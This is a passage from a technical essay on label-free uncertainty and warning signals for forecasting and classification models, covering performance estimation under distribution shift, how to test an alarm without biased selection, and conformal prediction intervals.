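$$\hat{x}_{k+1}-x_{k+1}=\big(\hat{x}_{k+1}-F(\hat{x}_k)\big)+\big(F(\hat{x}_k)-F(x_k)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state, $\hat{x}_k$ is the predicted state and $F$ is the true one-step rule. The first part is the new error the model makes in this step. The second is the existing error after the true dynamics have acted on it for one step. A local ensemble rebuilt at every step has no information about the old error, but it might well indicate where new errors are large.

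Li and colleagues ran a neural operator on a turbulent flow from 256 slightly different versions of one starting state, and 50 of the runs blew up after about step 140. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 runs had almost the same total error as the others, but their new errors were consistently larger. A signal that tracked new errors could have given an early warning, even though it would have correlated little with total error at the time.

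Wyrod and colleagues could calculate the new error at every step by running the true equations for one step from the predicted state. Repeating the regressions with this error would test the signals on what they are best suited to detect. Another regression, using the current signals to predict the total error ten or twenty steps later, would test whether they give any advance warning.

### What each signal adds

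Wyrod and colleagues conclude that the three signals are complementary. But variance enters the combined regression twice, once directly and once through drift, because it sets the sign of each step's drift. The gain from adding drift could therefore come partly from the history of the variance.

To check this, they could replace every Wasserstein drift distance with 1 and keep its sign. The running total would then count how often the variance had risen minus how often it had fallen. If the combined correlation stayed above 0.7, the distances would be adding nothing. They could also leave out each signal in turn, or replace the running total with the step number to see whether it mainly tracks elapsed time.

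Spread and autocorrelation may also work better multiplied than added. In the linear example given earlier, the growth factor is the autocorrelation multiplied by the ratio of the spreads at the two steps. A weighted sum of these quantities cannot represent that product, but a regression on their logarithms can, as long as the autocorrelation is positive.

The experiment also does not show whether a segment forecaster is needed. Wyrod and colleagues take the results as support for modelling several steps jointly, but they calculated the signals only for the version that draws segments without information about the present. They left out a conventional next-step model, which produces no segments but still has a spread. Running the same regression on that spread and lead time would show how much a user gains from sampling and matching segments.

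### When the system changes

All 500 starting points came from the same attractor as the training data, so the forecaster had been trained on many similar states. Wyrod and colleagues present the signals as useful for assessing stability out of distribution, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that the forecaster itself may do worse when conditions change.

A simple test would be to keep the model trained on Lorenz-63 and change the 28 in the second equation to 32. Each wing then circles a point at $Z=31$ instead of $Z=27$. The forecaster's only information about this change is the starting state. If that state lies outside the old attractor, the first match will be unusually poor, which could be a warning. But every later state in the forecast comes from the old pool of segments, so the signals will be the same as if the old system had passed through those states.

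In the real system, the change from 28 to 32 adds $4X$ to the rate of change of $Y$. Where $X$ is about 8.5, near the centre of a wing, this adds about 0.85 to $Y$ in a single step of 0.025 time units. The forecast omits this extra movement at every step, and none of the three signals reflects it. Applying the weights fitted at 28 to forecasts of the system at 32 would show how far the predicted errors fall short of the real ones.

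## Why every signal rests on an assumption

Any signal computed without ground truth has the same value whatever the outcome, so users can infer error from it only by assuming something about outcomes. A better signal would therefore not solve the problem that arises when a system such as Lorenz-63 changes. Researchers have studied assumptions of this kind most closely for classifiers, models that choose among fixed categories, and some hold surprisingly often.

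### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a forecaster predicts a city's electricity demand from the day's temperature. No day in its training record was hotter than 40 °C. Near the top of that range, demand rose by 2 megawatts (MW) per degree and reached 100 MW at 40 °C. Tomorrow will be 45 °C, so the forecaster extends that trend and predicts 110 MW.

The city could behave in at least two ways. If people keep switching on more air conditioners, demand reaches 110 MW and the forecast is exactly right. If every air conditioner is already on when the temperature reaches 40 °C, demand stays at 100 MW and the forecast is 10 MW too high.

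The argument against a universal signal has three premises:

1. A label-free signal depends only on the training data, the trained forecaster, the new input and perhaps some random numbers.
2. Two worlds can share all of these and still have different outcomes.
3. The forecast's error differs between the two worlds.

The first two premises imply that the signal has the same value in both worlds. The third implies that this value can't be the right error in both. If the signal's value is $r$ MW, it is off by $r$ in the first world and by $|10-r|$ in the second. These add up to at least 10, so the signal is off by at least 5 MW in one of the worlds. Training a hundred more networks doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

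The first premise is the definition of a label-free signal. The third fails only in special cases, such as a forecast of 105 MW, which is wrong by 5 MW in either world. To defend a signal, someone must therefore challenge the second premise by giving a reason to rule out one of the worlds. For example, an engineer might know that the city has plenty of unused air conditioners, but that knowledge does not come from the forecaster's output.

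Without such knowledge, a program can still report that 45 °C is outside the training range, since this depends only on the input. Disagreement between networks also proves that at least one of them is wrong. If one predicts 104 MW and another 112 MW, at least one is off by 4 MW or more, whatever the true value is. But the disagreement doesn't limit how large either error could be.

Uncertainty signals can also fail to flag bad predictions when the input is ordinary. If a power company builds a dam upstream of a gauge, the same rain and temperature will produce a different flow, but a forecaster with no information about the dam will produce forecasts with the same spread as before. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a similar case for classifiers, in which the inputs keep the same distribution but random errors corrupt the labels.

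### The formal result for classifiers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that the user knows the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training conditions, $p_s(x,y)$, and the distribution of inputs in the new conditions, $p_t(x)$, which is more than anyone could learn from finite data. Without restrictions on the classifier, the user can determine its accuracy in the new conditions if and only if these distributions, together with the user's assumptions, leave only one possible $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input.

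If the user knows $p_t(y\mid x)$, they can calculate the accuracy. To prove the converse, suppose that two versions of $p_t(y\mid x)$ both fit everything the user knows. Wherever they differ, let the classifier choose a label that is less likely in the first version than in the second. The classifier then makes more errors under the first version, but the user can't tell which version is correct.

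The result implies that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every classifier under every kind of change, but one could still work for a particular classifier or a particular kind of change.

A medical example shows why the kind of change matters. Suppose a clinic's classifier diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. Of 100 past patients, 20 had flu, and 18 of those had a fever. Another 8 had a fever without flu. The classifier was therefore wrong about 10 patients, since it also missed the 2 who had flu without a fever. This month, half of all patients have a fever, and there are two possible reasons.

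- The clinic now gives priority to feverish patients, but a feverish patient is as likely to have flu as before. This is covariate shift, in which $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The error rate rises to about 17%.
- Flu has spread to half the patients, but it causes fever as often as before. This is label shift, in which $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. The error rate is still 10%.

The records of who has a fever are the same in both cases, so a method that gives the right answer for one gives the wrong answer for the other. (Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier in their own example. That is slightly too strong, because they coincide for some symmetrical classifiers, but the argument needs only one case where they differ.)

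Covariate shift is the more common assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers still study label-free performance estimation mainly under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. Under covariate shift, a user can reweight past cases to match the new inputs. But Garg and colleagues also require every new input to lie within the range of the training inputs. A day at 45 °C breaks this condition, so there are no past cases to reweight.

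They also proposed a practical method that estimates the error rate as the share of predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the estimate is correct on familiar data. The estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but by 7 to 18 points on four datasets with new subtypes of familiar categories.

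### Disagreement between retrained networks

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds disagree about as often as either one is wrong. Measuring the disagreement takes no labels. In one test with image classifiers trained on 10,000 pictures, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images.

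Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated on the test data. With two classes, calibration means that if 80% of the networks choose class A for each image in a group, then 80% of those images really are in class A. More generally, let $q$ be the share of networks that choose A. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one picks A and the other picks B, which has probability

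$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

If the group is calibrated, a share $q$ of the images are in class A, and a randomly chosen network gets each of these wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ are in class B, and the network gets each of these wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore also $2q(1-q)$, or 32% for $q=0.8$. Calibration makes the true label behave like one more network's answer, as exchangeability does for ensemble spread.

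The equality holds for the group but not for single images. With $q=0.8$, a random network has a 20% chance of being wrong about an image in class A and an 80% chance of being wrong about one in class B. The 32% error rate is an average over both classes, while the disagreement is the same for each image.

Users also can't confirm the assumption without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable when disagreement is high and users most need a warning.

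The results under changed conditions are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. In networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. When Garg and colleagues tested the method on their four datasets with new subtypes, it was off by 21 to 30 percentage points.

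*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also notes that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four AI models could tell which way eye-chart symbols pointed. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. But the models shared a bias toward answering "right", which partly explains why the majority was correct on a chart where every symbol pointed right. If the symbols had all pointed left, the same bias could have produced agreement on wrong answers.

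### Agreement that follows the same line as accuracy

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, replaced calibration with a different assumption. Earlier researchers had plotted many classifiers' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, and often found a nearly straight line. (The line is straightest after a transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.) Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows almost the same line. A user can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels on the new data, and use it to predict accuracy:

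$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b$$

For ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the agreement line has $a = 0.972$ and $b = -0.274$. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, this line gives an estimated accuracy of about 71% on ImageNetV2. The line fitted to true accuracy gives 69%.

The method includes a partial check on itself, which is how closely the points follow a straight line. The table shows the $R^2$ of that fit on four datasets, where 1 means a perfect fit.

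| New data | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either, so a poor linear fit for agreement is a reason not to trust the estimate. However, Baek and colleagues only observed this link across datasets, and it remains unproven. Different labels on the new data would have moved the accuracy line without changing the agreement line. The slopes also matched only for neural networks, not for other types of classifier such as random forests.

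*Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) found that both linear relationships weaken as calibration gets worse, so this method may still depend partly on the earlier assumption. It also compared several measures of disagreement. One based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, was among the best at detecting that images had been altered but the worst at estimating the error rate. A signal that detects a change in conditions can therefore be poor at estimating how much harm the change does.

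Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the approach much more broadly in *ODP-Bench*, applying ten label-free methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets and checking whether each method ranked the models in order of accuracy. For the agreement method, the rank correlation ranged from 0.996 on ImageNetV2 to −0.637 on the tissue images, where it tended to put the worse models first. Most methods did well on images with artificial blur or noise, which earlier studies had relied on heavily.

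The ten methods did worst on three datasets made up of groups that a model is likely to misjudge. For example, classifiers that learn hair colour from photographs of celebrities see few blond men in training and confidently label them as not blond. On each dataset, at most one method had a rank correlation above 0.7.

### Searching for the worst plausible world

A third approach looks for an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from a simple identity. For a classifier $h$ and any other labelling rule $h'$, define the disagreement discrepancy as

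$$\Delta(h,h') = (\text{disagreement on new data}) - (\text{disagreement on familiar data})$$

If $h'$ is the true labelling rule, disagreement with it is error, so

$$\text{error on new data} = \text{error on familiar data} + \Delta(h,\text{truth})$$

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. In terms of the two-worlds argument, the critic represents a world that fits the past but makes the classifier look as bad as possible. The method then assumes that the real world is no worse:

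$$\Delta(h,\text{truth}) \le \Delta(h,\text{critic})$$

Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate on familiar data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar cases and 30% of new ones. The discrepancy is 28 points, so the error on new data should be at most 38%, plus an allowance for having a limited sample. With $n_s$ familiar and $n_t$ new cases, and a probability $\delta$ that the sample is misleading, the allowance is

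$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_s+4n_t)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_s n_t}}$$

For 10,000 cases of each kind and a $\delta$ of 1%, it adds about 3.4 points.

The assumption is plausible only if the critic comes from a restricted set. A critic that could assign any label to any new case would disagree with the classifier on all of them, and the limit would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg used linear critics, which draw a straight boundary through features extracted by a neural network. They argue that if every simple rule that fits past data implies a low error, a low error is more likely than a complicated true rule.

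Rosenfeld and Garg's limit held in almost every test, including some where accuracy fell by 70%. The few exceptions all involved one type of learned features. Three earlier methods often overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower. But apart from the sampling allowance, the assumption is equivalent to the limit itself, so the only evidence for it is the cases where the limit held. Rosenfeld and Garg state that no limit is possible without assumptions.

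Two papers from 2025 examined weak points in the method. One of them, *ODD*, covers the case where the correct label for the same input changes between the old and new data. The limit then needs an extra term, which a user can't calculate without labels from the new data.

The other problem lies in how the critic is trained. Disagreement is a count, which standard training methods can't maximise directly, so researchers use a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that existing substitutes can fail even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic, because the critic with the best training score may not be the one that disagrees most. Their corrected version found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. Some earlier limits were therefore too low, even under the method's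 own assumption.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also uses forced disagreement to raise alarms, for models that make predictions from tables of labelled examples. It is easier to make such a model give conflicting predictions on unfamiliar data, so the method measures how easily this happens on batches known to be familiar and flags a new batch that falls outside the usual range.

### From whole datasets to single forecasts

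The two-worlds argument applies unchanged to forecasts. If anything, forecasts are harder, because a river can rise to any level above the forecast, while a classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%. The three replies apply less well to forecasts, because they estimate average accuracy over many cases and a relief worker has to judge a single forecast.

The calibration result carries over most directly, because its counterpart is the spread-error equation. For two models, the squared difference between their predictions is exactly twice the ensemble variance. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) uses the average of this squared difference to study agreement lines for models that predict numbers. It proves that, in a simplified type of neural network, the lines for disagreement and error can have the same slope but different intercepts,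 in which case an estimate read from the disagreement line would be off by a constant amount. A common technique to prevent overfitting also makes the relationship only approximately linear.

Even with matching lines, a weather service could use the method only to estimate its average error over a summer, not to find out which nights had bad forecasts. Methods that check whether a classifier's answers are spread across all the categories, such as those that *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares, have the same limit because they need many predictions to measure that spread.

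The limit from the critic is useless for a single case. With 10,000 familiar cases, one new case and a $\delta$ of 1%, the sampling allowance alone is about 152 percentage points, which is more than the highest possible error rate. But the idea behind the limit is still useful. A river service could search for a model that fits the past record as well as its own but gives the most different forecast for tonight. The result would depend heavily on which models the search allowed. Straight-line extrapolations of the record, for example, would give a much narrower range than curved ones.

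The three signals from the segment forecaster are meant for single forecasts, so each needs an assumption that holds for every individual forecast. The table lists each assumption with an invented example that breaks it. The last row covers the running total, where drift counts as negative when the ensemble variance falls.

| Signal | Assumption needed to read it as error | Example that breaks the assumption |
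|---|---|---|
| Spread | The truth is exchangeable with the members. | Three networks predict a demand of 109, 110 and 111 MW at 45 °C, and the real demand is 100 MW. The spread is 1 MW and the error is 10 MW. |
| Segment autocorrelation | Errors are larger when the link between one step and the next is weaker. | Segments go from 4, 5 and 6 m to 5, 6 and 7 m, so the autocorrelation is 1. A dam then releases water and the river reaches 9 m. On another river, a weir brings levels of 4, 5 and 6 m to 5.01, 4.99 and 5.01 m. The autocorrelation is 0, but the forecast is within about 1 cm. |
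| Wasserstein drift | A model that is wrong about a moment will describe it differently the next time. | Both sets of samples put the river at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 m, so the drift is 0. The river reaches 8 m. Like the stubborn forecaster, the model is consistent and wrong. |
| Running total of signed drift | The error shrinks when the ensemble variance falls. | A forecast stays 3 m too low while the ensemble variance falls at every step. The total keeps falling and the error does not change. |

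## How to test a warning signal

Any of these assumptions can fail, but past cases with known outcomes show how often they have held. A river service with ten years of forecasts and gauge readings can compute the signal for each old forecast, compare the forecast with the reading, and count how many of the bad forecasts the signal would have flagged. The result applies to future forecasts only if they resemble the ones in the test. If the signal flagged 80% of the bad forecasts on ordinary winter days, the service can expect roughly the same on such days next winter, but it has learned very little about record floods.

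### Dividing up the past

A developer uses past cases both to set up a signal, for instance to choose its threshold, and to test it. The two sets of cases must be different, and a random split is not enough because neighbouring days are alike. If Monday and Wednesday are in the set-up data and Tuesday is in the test data, the test is too easy. It is safer to set up the signal on earlier years and test it on later ones, since users will also apply it to data from after the set-up period.

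*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 pretrained time-series models, which learn from large collections of data and then forecast new series without retraining. The study used forecasts with known outcomes to correct each model's stated probabilities, then measured how wrong the corrected probabilities were on other forecasts. A correction based on the earliest 20% of the forecasts reduced the error by 37%, while one based on randomly drawn forecasts reduced it by 67%. Users have only past outcomes to work from, so a developer who split the data at random would have expected almost twice the benefit that a user could get.

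If people will use the signal on new systems, the developer should split the data by system. Suppose a service has records from 200 gauged rivers and wants to issue warnings on rivers without gauges. It should set up the signal without any records from 40 of the gauged rivers, then test it only on those 40. Otherwise the test will include rivers whose typical errors the developer already used to set up the signal.

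Neither split necessarily imitates a change in conditions. To imitate one, a developer can withhold a whole regime, such as every year with a major flood, retrain the forecaster and set the threshold without those years, and then test the signal on the floods. If there are several regimes to withhold, the worst result matters as much as the average, because nobody knows which of them the next change will resemble. It may also resemble none of them, so a signal that works on withheld floods can still fail after someone builds a dam.

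### Choosing a measure, a baseline and a threshold

The right measure depends on how people will use the signal. If they will use it to rank forecasts, a developer can test it with the AUSE or the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad forecast has a higher signal than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both measures depend only on the order of the signals.

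For sizing, the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can have good coverage without being useful. If it gives the same range every day, based on all past outcomes, that range may well contain 90% of future outcomes, but it can't help anyone tell a risky day from a safe one. For alarming, the developer needs to measure the share of bad forecasts that set off the alarm and the share of good forecasts that do, both at the threshold people will use.

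A signal should also outperform alternatives that take less computation. Predicted flow ranked the errors of the river networks almost as well as the spread did, and lead time alone can produce a high correlation with error. For a fair comparison, each signal should flag the same number of forecasts. If the 5% of forecasts with the widest spread include 40 bad ones, and the 5% with the highest predicted flow include 38, running ten networks adds very little to the warning.

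The developer should choose the signal and its threshold before looking at the test cases. Suppose the developer instead tries 20 useless signals on a test with ten bad forecasts, and each signal flags half of all forecasts at random. Any one signal has about a 5% chance of flagging at least eight of the ten, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 68%. If the developer reports only that signal, it will look like a good alarm. Trying 20 thresholds for the same signal causes a milder version of this problem.

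### Selecting cases by their outcome

Testing a flood warning only on days when floods occurred makes even an ideal forecast look bad. Suppose the truth $y$ is the sum of a predictable signal $s$ and unpredictable noise $e$, both following bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast is $s$, and its average error over all cases is zero.

Now keep only the cases where $y$ is above 2. Many of them are there partly because the noise happened to be high, and no forecast could have included that. Since signal and noise have equal variance, each contributes half of a given outcome on average, so the average forecast is half the average outcome. The truth has variance 2, and the average outcome above 2 is

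$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid y>2] = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\varphi(\sqrt{2})}{1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})} \approx 2.64$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The average forecast is therefore 1.32, which is too low by 1.32. The table compares this with selecting cases by the forecast.

| Threshold | Outcome above threshold: average outcome | Outcome above threshold: average forecast | Forecast above threshold: average outcome | Forecast above threshold: average forecast |
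|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.92 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 3.51 | 1.75 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Selecting cases by outcome produces a shortfall that grows with the threshold, which could easily be mistaken for the model's inability to extrapolate. There is no shortfall at any threshold if the cases are selected by forecast instead.

The same selection distorts a test of the spread. An ideal ensemble for this system has a spread of 1, which matches its typical error over all cases. Among outcomes above 2, its root-mean-square error is 1.52, so its spread would wrongly appear too small.

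An alarm that goes off every day would get a perfect score if it were tested only on disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that a deliberately bad forecast can also win such a test. In their simulation, one third of the variance was predictable. They compared the ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that always added 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the average absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the ideal forecast had an average error of 1.35 and the extremist 1.16. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that people therefore have a reason to exaggerate if they expect their forecasts to be judged only after a disaster.

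Both papers address this problem by grouping cases by what was forecast. This can change which model looks better. For example, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics-based forecast's advantage over GraphCast on record winds disappeared when they compared the two only where both had predicted a record. A warning signal can be tested in the same way by grouping forecasts by the signal's value, which a user has when making a decision.

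### When bad forecasts are rare

If bad forecasts are rare, even a fairly accurate warning signal will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 2% of forecasts are bad, and the signal flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 forecasts, 200 are bad, and the signal flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 good forecasts. Only 160 of the 650 flagged forecasts are bad, or about one in four.

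In general, if a share $b$ of forecasts are bad, the alarm flags a share $d$ of the bad ones and a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

The next table keeps the same alarm and changes how common bad forecasts are.

| Share of forecasts that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 2% | 25% |
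| 0.2% | 3% |

An alarm that is right 94% of the time when tested on equal numbers of good and bad forecasts will be right much less often for a user who rarely gets bad forecasts. The developer should therefore report $d$ and $f$ and let users put in their own value of $b$.

Whether one correct alarm in four is good enough depends on how people respond to an alarm. It may be enough if a hydrologist spends ten minutes checking each flagged forecast, but if each alarm stops payments to a community, three unnecessary stops for each justified one may be too many. The absence of an alarm is also informative, because only 40 of the 9,350 forecasts without one are bad, or about 0.4%, compared with 2% of all forecasts.

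Reducing false alarms usually helps more here than catching more failures. If the alarm flagged every bad forecast but still flagged 5% of the good ones, 29% of alarms would be correct. If it still missed a fifth of the bad forecasts but flagged only 1% of the good ones, 62% of alarms would be correct.

Rare failures also make the test imprecise. A thousand past forecasts would contain about 20 bad ones. If the alarm flagged 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 56% to 94%.

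### An alarm tested on unfamiliar laws

*Inferring constitutive forces from noisy Allen–Cahn movies with moment equations* (Jung and Kim, 2026) tests several warning signals in a way that follows much of this advice. The Allen–Cahn equation describes how the boundary between two phases of a material moves. The paper's partly learned method estimates the force law behind this motion from a noisy simulated movie of the boundary. A user who applied the method to a real material would not know the true law, so Jung and Kim tested whether any signal could reveal a bad estimate without it.

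Jung and Kim used 84 force laws, with one movie of each. Twelve resembled the training laws, twelve had coefficients outside the training range, and 60 had a mathematical form that the method could not represent exactly. An estimate counted as a failure if the force error was above 1%, and 43 of the 84 failed. They set each alarm's threshold beforehand, at a level that 5% of a separate set of familiar cases exceeded. The table shows five of the signals.

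| Signal | AUROC | Familiar laws flagged (of 12) | Failures missed (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between a simpler and a more flexible fit | 0.998 | 1 | 0 |
| Mismatch left in the equations after fitting | 0.939 | 1 | 6 |
| Disagreement between training seeds | 0.846 | 1 | 5 |
| Error in predicting the movie's last frames | 0.580 | 0 | 38 |
| Smallest singular value (how well the movie pins down the force) | 0.500 | 3 | 41 |

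The best alarm measured how much two fits of the same movie differed, one using a simpler formula for the force and the other a more flexible one. It flagged all 43 failures. But it also flagged seven of the twelve laws with coefficients outside the training range, although the estimates for all twelve were accurate. This may be because these forces were too complicated for the simpler formula but not for the flexible one. The alarm was therefore partly responding to unfamiliar laws, whether or not the estimates were bad.

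These false alarms would matter more in practice, because failures would be rarer than in the test, where they made up half the cases. If only 2% of estimates for unfamiliar laws were bad, and the alarm flagged all the bad estimates and seven twelfths of the good ones, only about one in thirty flagged estimates would be bad.

The AUROC of 0.998 suggests that the signal itself was better than its threshold, which was set on familiar laws. On unfamiliar laws, the signal misordered only about four of the 1,763 possible pairs of a failure and a success (43 × 41). A higher threshold would have caught every failure with about four false alarms at most. But Jung and Kim would have needed known errors on unfamiliar laws to find that threshold, and a user would not have any.

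Disagreement between training seeds, the closest of these signals to an ordinary ensemble's spread, missed five failures. The mismatch signal missed six, even though it had a higher AUROC, so a ranking measure can't replace a count of alarms at the chosen threshold.

The smallest singular value is a signal that works for one kind of failure but not for another. It is small when the movie contains too little information to determine the force. In a separate experiment, Jung and Kim used a closely related measure on movies that started late, some of which no longer showed any boundary. It separated the movies without a boundary, whose errors were at least 22%, from the rest, whose errors were below 6.5%. In the test with 84 laws, the movies usually contained enough information but the method assumed the wrong form for the force, and the signal missed almost every failure.

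Checking the estimate against the last frames of the movie did not help much either. A wrong force can still predict the next few frames well, and the check missed 38 failures. Jung and Kim conclude that none of the signals they tested can certify an estimate when the true law is unknown.

### Intervals sized from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of a range around each new forecast. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, describe the simplest version, in which the user trains a model on some of the data and then measures its errors on other past cases. To get a range that should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$, the user sorts the $n$ absolute errors and picks the one in position

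$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The range is the new forecast plus or minus that error. With 19 past errors and a target of 90%, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 40 cm, the range for tonight's river level is the forecast plus or minus 40 cm.

This works if the new error is exchangeable with the past ones, which makes it equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all 20 errors are sorted. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest past error. If the model is poor, the ranges will be wide but will still have the right coverage.

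Conformal prediction can also correct the size of a warning signal. A service could divide each past error by that day's spread, sort the ratios and pick the one in position $k$. If that ratio is 4, the range for a new forecast is plus or minus four times its spread. The ranges are wider on days when the members disagree more, and they have the right coverage overall even if the original spread was far too small.

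The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 90% of days are calm and the ranges cover 99% of outcomes on those days, total coverage can be 90% even if the ranges cover only 9% of outcomes on the remaining days, and those may be the flood days. A service could calibrate the ranges separately for days with high predicted flow, but that group would need at least nine past cases for a 90% range and 99 for a 99% range.

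The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a limit for a version that scores each past case with a model trained only on earlier ones. If the cases are independent, the coverage is at least

$$1-2\alpha-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(P_i,P_{n+1})$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution that past case $i$ came from, and $P_{n+1}$ is the distribution of the new case. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guaranteed coverage is 90% if nothing has changed, 70% if the average distance is 0.1, and 0% if it is 0.45. Actual coverage may be much higher than the guarantee.

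*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this distance impractical to estimate without knowing the formulas for the distributions. Part of the distance also depends on outcomes that have not happened yet. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates the loss of coverage due to changed inputs from the loss due to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. A power company can use tomorrow's temperature forecast to measure the first change but not the second. If no past day was as hot as tomorrow will be, the distance between past days and tomorrow is 1 and the guarantee no longer ensures any coverage.

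*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that methods which give recent cases more weight lose little coverage if conditions drift slowly enough. After a sudden change, such as a new dam, they lose little coverage only once there are plenty of cases from after the change, so their ranges are least reliable just after the dam opens.

Achour and colleagues applied the simple version to hourly electricity data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. With a year of past data, several pretrained models had coverage below the 90% target at three and seven days ahead. The researchers attribute this to the data not being exchangeable. Some of the models had worse coverage with a year of data than with 93 days, perhaps because a year of errors mixes different seasons.

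### Calibration on a new dataset

Someone who wants to forecast a new series may have no record of past forecast errors. Pretrained models are attractive here because they need no training on the series and usually give a range or a set of probabilities with each forecast. The user then has to rely on tests that other people ran on other data.

Adler and colleagues tested five such models on six datasets, including hourly product reviews, blood glucose and daily crime reports. For probabilities from 10% to 90%, they compared the stated probability that the outcome would fall below a given value with how often it did, then averaged the differences. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst). The models generally scored close to 0.05 or below on five of the datasets, but all of them did much worse on monthly patent counts, where their ranges were too narrow. A user who had seen only the other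 five results would have had no reason to expect this.

Calibration did carry over on average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* used a similar score on 55 dataset configurations, and models from three of the same families (Chronos-Bolt, TiRex and TimesFM) had average scores between 0.05 and 0.07. But an average over 55 configurations is a poor guide to any one of them, so a user with a single series needs to know how much the score varies and whether the series is more like the glucose data or the patent data.

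Some faults also recur across studies. In that study, the 80% ranges from Sundial, a generative model, covered only 40% of outcomes. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found that Sundial was similarly overconfident on Polish electricity data too recent to have been in its training set. A user could reasonably expect its ranges to be too narrow on a new series as well.

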